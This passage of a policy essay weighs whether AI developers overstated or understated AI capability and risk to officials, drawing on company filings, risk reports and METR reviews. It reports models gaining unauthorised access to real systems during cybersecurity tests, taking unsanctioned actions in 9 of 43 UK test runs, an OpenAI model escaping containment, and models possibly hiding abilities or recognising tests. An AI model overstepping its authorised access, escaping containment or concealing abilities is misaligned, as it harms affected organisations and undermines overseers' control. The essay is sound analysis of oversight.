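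The forecast about biology is hard to score because it depended on nobody taking precautions. In a reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for weapons. That is evidence of a growing danger, but in June 2026, a month before the forecast fell due, he still wrote that biological risks might soon follow those in cybersecurity.

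Anthropic's most important forecast, that AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, has another year to come true. AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had been an open problem since 1859. AI is less reliable in ordinary professional work. Anthropic reported that November that its strongest public model matched a human professional on 41% of a set of real freelance projects.

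These results also weaken the AI Now Institute's objection that developers were measuring progress towards AGI with closed questions that have clear answers, such as those in a test called Humanity's Last Exam. The objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, for which nobody had an answer key. Sarma and colleagues do share some of the Institute's concern, and note that models often reach the top of leading tests within two years of release.

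A forecast can come true even if its author lacked good grounds for it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no record of resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate forecasters against, so in 2025 officials could not have known how much weight Anthropic's dates deserved. They had reason to hesitate, because a panel of computer scientists, economists and industry professionals surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute at the time expected slower progress than company leaders did, as described in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. So far, progress in mathematics and hacking has been closer to what the companies described.

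The criticism that the forecasts were wrong therefore fails for most of those whose dates have passed. It still has some force against OpenAI's filing, which based its call for urgent action on a claim that had no date and could never turn out to be wrong.

### Did the forecasts justify the favours?

In 2025 OpenAI cited the approach of AGI to argue for relief from state laws. A year later Amodei cited the approach of powerful AI to argue for giving government the power to block models. Since nearly the same forecast led to opposite requests, the forecast alone cannot justify either. Sarma and colleagues note that two people who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions because they differ in their aims, constraints and tolerance for risk.

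Some of the favours developers ask for do follow from their forecasts. If training a frontier model will take five gigawatts, a developer has a good reason to ask for faster permits for power lines. The forecasts are a much weaker argument for preempting state rules without a federal replacement, since a technology about to transform society would seem to need more supervision. The charge that developers turned forecasts into favours is strongest for preemption and for OpenAI's claim that copyright law could end the race for AI.

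The AI Now Institute extends the charge to warnings of catastrophe. It argues that people who warn of existential risk make flawed systems look all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race with China, which has led to aggressive export controls. This argument has some support, because Anthropic did cite the risk of biological weapons and competition from China when it argued for tighter controls on chips. But if boasts and warnings both count as promotion, a developer could avoid the charge only by saying nothing. Promotion also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic used its warnings in 2026 to ask for rules that could keep its own models off the market.

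### How demands for evidence can delay rules

An academic version of the deflation critique doesn't depend on anyone lying. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring strong evidence before officials act can prevent them from ever getting that evidence. Developers hold most of the evidence about their models. Officials could obtain it through a disclosure rule, but opponents object that such a rule is "not evidence-based". Without the rule, the evidence stays inside the companies and officials still lack a reason to act.

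Their example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. The assistant was harmless, but other developers could have learned from an explanation.

Casper and colleagues also warn against taking comfort from a clean safety record. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings before the tenth.

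They compare the AI debate with earlier ones over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies facing regulation kept insisting that the evidence was not yet good enough. They print three passages with the subject removed and invite readers to guess the source. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from a 2024 letter about SB 1047 that Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Governor Newsom.

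The passages sound alike, but a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic in one debate and a sound objection in another, and the wording alone doesn't show which it is. The tobacco comparison also fits poorly with companies whose leaders signed a statement on extinction. Casper and colleagues mostly quote politicians, academics and investors. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 relied on an argument about federal authority, not a lack of evidence.

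Industry has links to the academic side of the debate. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based policy had business affiliations that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. A note was later added to the article acknowledging that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the affiliations were not named.

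A fair way to apply the critique is to ask whether a company that wants more evidence also supports ways of getting it. Anthropic does well on this test, even in its cautious March 2025 filing, because it wanted the government to have its own testers. Google and OpenAI do worse because both wanted testing to stay voluntary. Casper and colleagues would settle at first for rules about process, such as duties to document and report. These are close to the transparency rules that Anthropic requested in 2024 and other developers resisted.

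### The companies' reply: published risk reports

Developers can answer the charge of concealment by pointing to what they publish. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), released in October 2025, assesses the risk that the company's own models would act against its intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. It rates this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, alongside the report.

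Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. One section discusses how the company could be wrong about misalignment. For example, models might hide abilities, or might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Some of the contents are embarrassing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an episode in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and another in which Anthropic accidentally trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A company that only wanted to reassure officials would have left these out.

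METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with Anthropic, let outsiders assess whether AI agents inside the companies could go rogue.

### What METR made of Anthropic's report

METR's reviews show how strong the reply is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

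Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

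This supports the deflation critique in a limited but important way. Anthropic reached a conclusion that informed outsiders share, but publicly expressed more confidence in the reasons for it than they had. The reasons matter to an official because risk that is low thanks to safeguards may stay low as models improve, whereas if it is low only because models are weak, each better model reduces the margin of safety.

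METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR thus thought Anthropic might have understated what its AI could do, which is the opposite of what the inflation critique predicts.

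According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since helping rivals go faster would defeat the purpose of pacing. But officials can't check the redacted evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgment, whereas before they had only Anthropic's word.

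Anthropic's February report had fared worse. It called the risk from automated research very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic later corrected another part of the report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had run 133 million conversations with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were off, on platforms that the February report had not considered. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had caused real-world danger, but it raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

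When new information arrived, Anthropic tended to conclude that its own risks were worse than it had thought. This would be expected if the deflation critique were right, but it also tends to happen whenever people look for problems, and Anthropic did much of the looking. The evidence is also lopsided because a company that publishes 186 pages gives its critics far more to find than one that publishes ten.

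### What Congress heard about the hacking incidents

The clearest case of deflation in a message to officials concerns a few weeks in the summer of 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them.

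In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic gave the public a different account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, where it blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

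The difference matters for legislation. A misconfiguration calls for more careful setup by whoever runs the tests, while a model that will do harm to finish a task might call for a law on what developers can release. Anthropic later walked back the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The mistake may have been honest, but it gave legislators the milder explanation.

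Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to Amodei on 2 September that Anthropic had withheld the logs he wanted and had not fully answered most of his questions. Those questions included how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Casar made a similar complaint to OpenAI.

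A week after his letter, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Congress and the public learned of the fourth incident from Anthropic itself, which counts against a charge of deliberate concealment.

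### A senator's arithmetic

A developer could have misled officials in both directions at once, because the two critiques are about different beliefs. Take an invented senator who estimates the risk from advanced AI by multiplying two probabilities:

expected risk = P(capable AI soon) × P(serious harm if so)

Suppose a senator puts the chance of capable AI soon at 0.2 and the chance of serious harm, if it comes, at 0.1. The expected risk is 0.02. An AI company then persuades the senator that capable AI is twice as likely, at 0.4, but also reassures the senator that developers have the dangers under control. Whether the expected risk rises or falls depends on how much this reassurance lowers the senator's estimate of the chance of harm.

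| | P(capable AI soon) | P(serious harm if so) | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Strong reassurance | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| Moderate reassurance | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Weak reassurance | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.032 |

The message doubles the first probability, so the senator's worry falls only if the second drops by more than half. If the reassurance lowers the second by less than that, the senator ends up more worried than before, even though the company played down the danger. A critic who reads only the reassuring paragraphs would miss this.

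The critiques are about whether officials believed more or less than the evidence warranted, whereas these figures show how the senator's beliefs changed. Suppose a careful reading of the evidence would have given 0.3 for capable AI and 0.1 for harm, for an expected risk of 0.03. After moderate reassurance, the senator overestimates the chance of capable AI by a third and underestimates the risk by a third, so both critiques are true of the senator at the same time.

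The strong forms of the two critiques conflict, however. Suppose the harshest critics of AGI talk were right, and the evidence supported only a 0.02 chance of capable AI soon. If such AI had a 0.1 chance of causing harm, the warranted risk estimate would be 0.002. The senator's estimate of 0.012, even after strong reassurance, would be six times too high. For the senator to be too relaxed, the company would have had to persuade him or her that the chance of such AI causing harm was below 0.005. Someone who says developers wildly exaggerated AI's power will therefore struggle to argue that they also left officials too calm about dangers that only powerful AI could cause.

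The two critiques do not conflict over harms from existing AI, which the formula leaves out. The AI Now Institute worries about nurses who have no say in how hospitals use AI, and about facial recognition in classrooms. Those harms do not depend on AGI, so talk of AGI could make officials too excited about the future and too careless about the present. In that sense the institute's inflation critique includes a deflation critique, though about different dangers from the ones that worry METR.

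### Willingness to legislate

A senator can also become more worried and less willing to act. Suppose a bill would halve the risk of a harm that the senator values avoiding at 1,000 units. Before the message, the senator puts the risk at 2%, so the bill is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 10 units. The senator expects the lost innovation to be worth 8 units, and so supports the bill.

If the company's reassurance is weak, its message raises the expected risk to 0.032 and the value of the bill to 16. But the company also argues that regulation would give China the lead, and the senator now puts the bill's cost at 25. So the senator votes against the bill, despite believing that AI is more dangerous than they previously thought.

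OpenAI's March 2025 filing fits this pattern better than it fits the idea of soothing officials, because its warnings about China could have left a reader both alarmed and opposed to regulation. The deflation critique also covers this case, because it concerns officials' readiness to legislate as well as their level of worry.

### When "both partly true" is a finding

It is easy to say that each side has a point, and the statement is often a way to avoid deciding. It counts as a finding about developers only under certain conditions:

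- *It names the belief that each critique is about.* "Officials overestimated how soon AI would arrive and underestimated the case for a law" is a claim that evidence could refute. "Companies both hyped and downplayed AI" is too vague for that.
- *It compares each belief with the evidence available at the time.* Anthropic's forecasts look better in December 2026 than they did in March 2025, but a critic in 2025 could not have used the Riemann hypothesis.
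- *It concerns the same officials in the same period.* If Anthropic convinced one committee that AI was close and Google convinced another that its risks were overrated, no official need have held both mistaken beliefs.
- *It keeps the numbers consistent.* The overstatement of capability has to be small enough, or the reassurance strong enough, for the risk to end up too low.

OpenAI's 2025 filing comes closest to fitting both critiques in a single message. It overstated the stakes of the race and said little about the dangers of American models, to the same audience at the same time. Its effect on that audience's beliefs is unknown. Anthropic's messages of 2025 and 2026 fit less well. The inflation critique is weak because Anthropic's forecasts with specific dates have mostly held up, and the deflation critique rests on particular lapses, such as the letter to Congress.

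### Why messages do not reveal what officials believed

Officials hear about AI from many people besides developers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own cybersecurity tests on Claude Mythos 5 and found that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum on AGI that two nonprofits held for policymakers inside the US Capitol in September 2025.

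Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, may have moved Congress more than any filing. He resigned in alarm in September 2026, as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, and his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views on X within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. The letter may be only part of the reason, because the senators had also just seen a summer of hacking incidents.

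Officials may also draw the opposite conclusion from the one a company intends. After an OpenAI model escaped its containment, Senator Chris Murphy wrote that both the news and the company's flippancy about it should "scare the hell out of everyone", in a post that Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* quotes. Casar told Anthropic that its incomplete answers signalled a lack of seriousness. In both cases a company's attempt at calm seems to have made a legislator more worried. An alarming message can also fail, since an official who suspects a company of seeking regulatory capture will discount its warnings.

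Actions are not a much better guide to belief. In October 2026 the White House ordered companies to report AI security incidents after Anthropic disclosed some that involved government systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Officials may have done this because they thought advanced AI was dangerous, or only because they wanted to hear sooner about intrusions into their own computers. Votes on bills are just as ambiguous, because a legislator may oppose a rule out of doubt about the danger, fear of China or loyalty to a party leader.

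To measure the effect of company messages, researchers would have to ask officials for their estimates before and after they hear the messages. They could brief some legislative staff on the forecast alone and give others the same briefing with the danger included. They could then ask, in separate questions, how soon the staff expect capable AI, how likely they think serious harm is, and whether they would advise voting for a particular bill.
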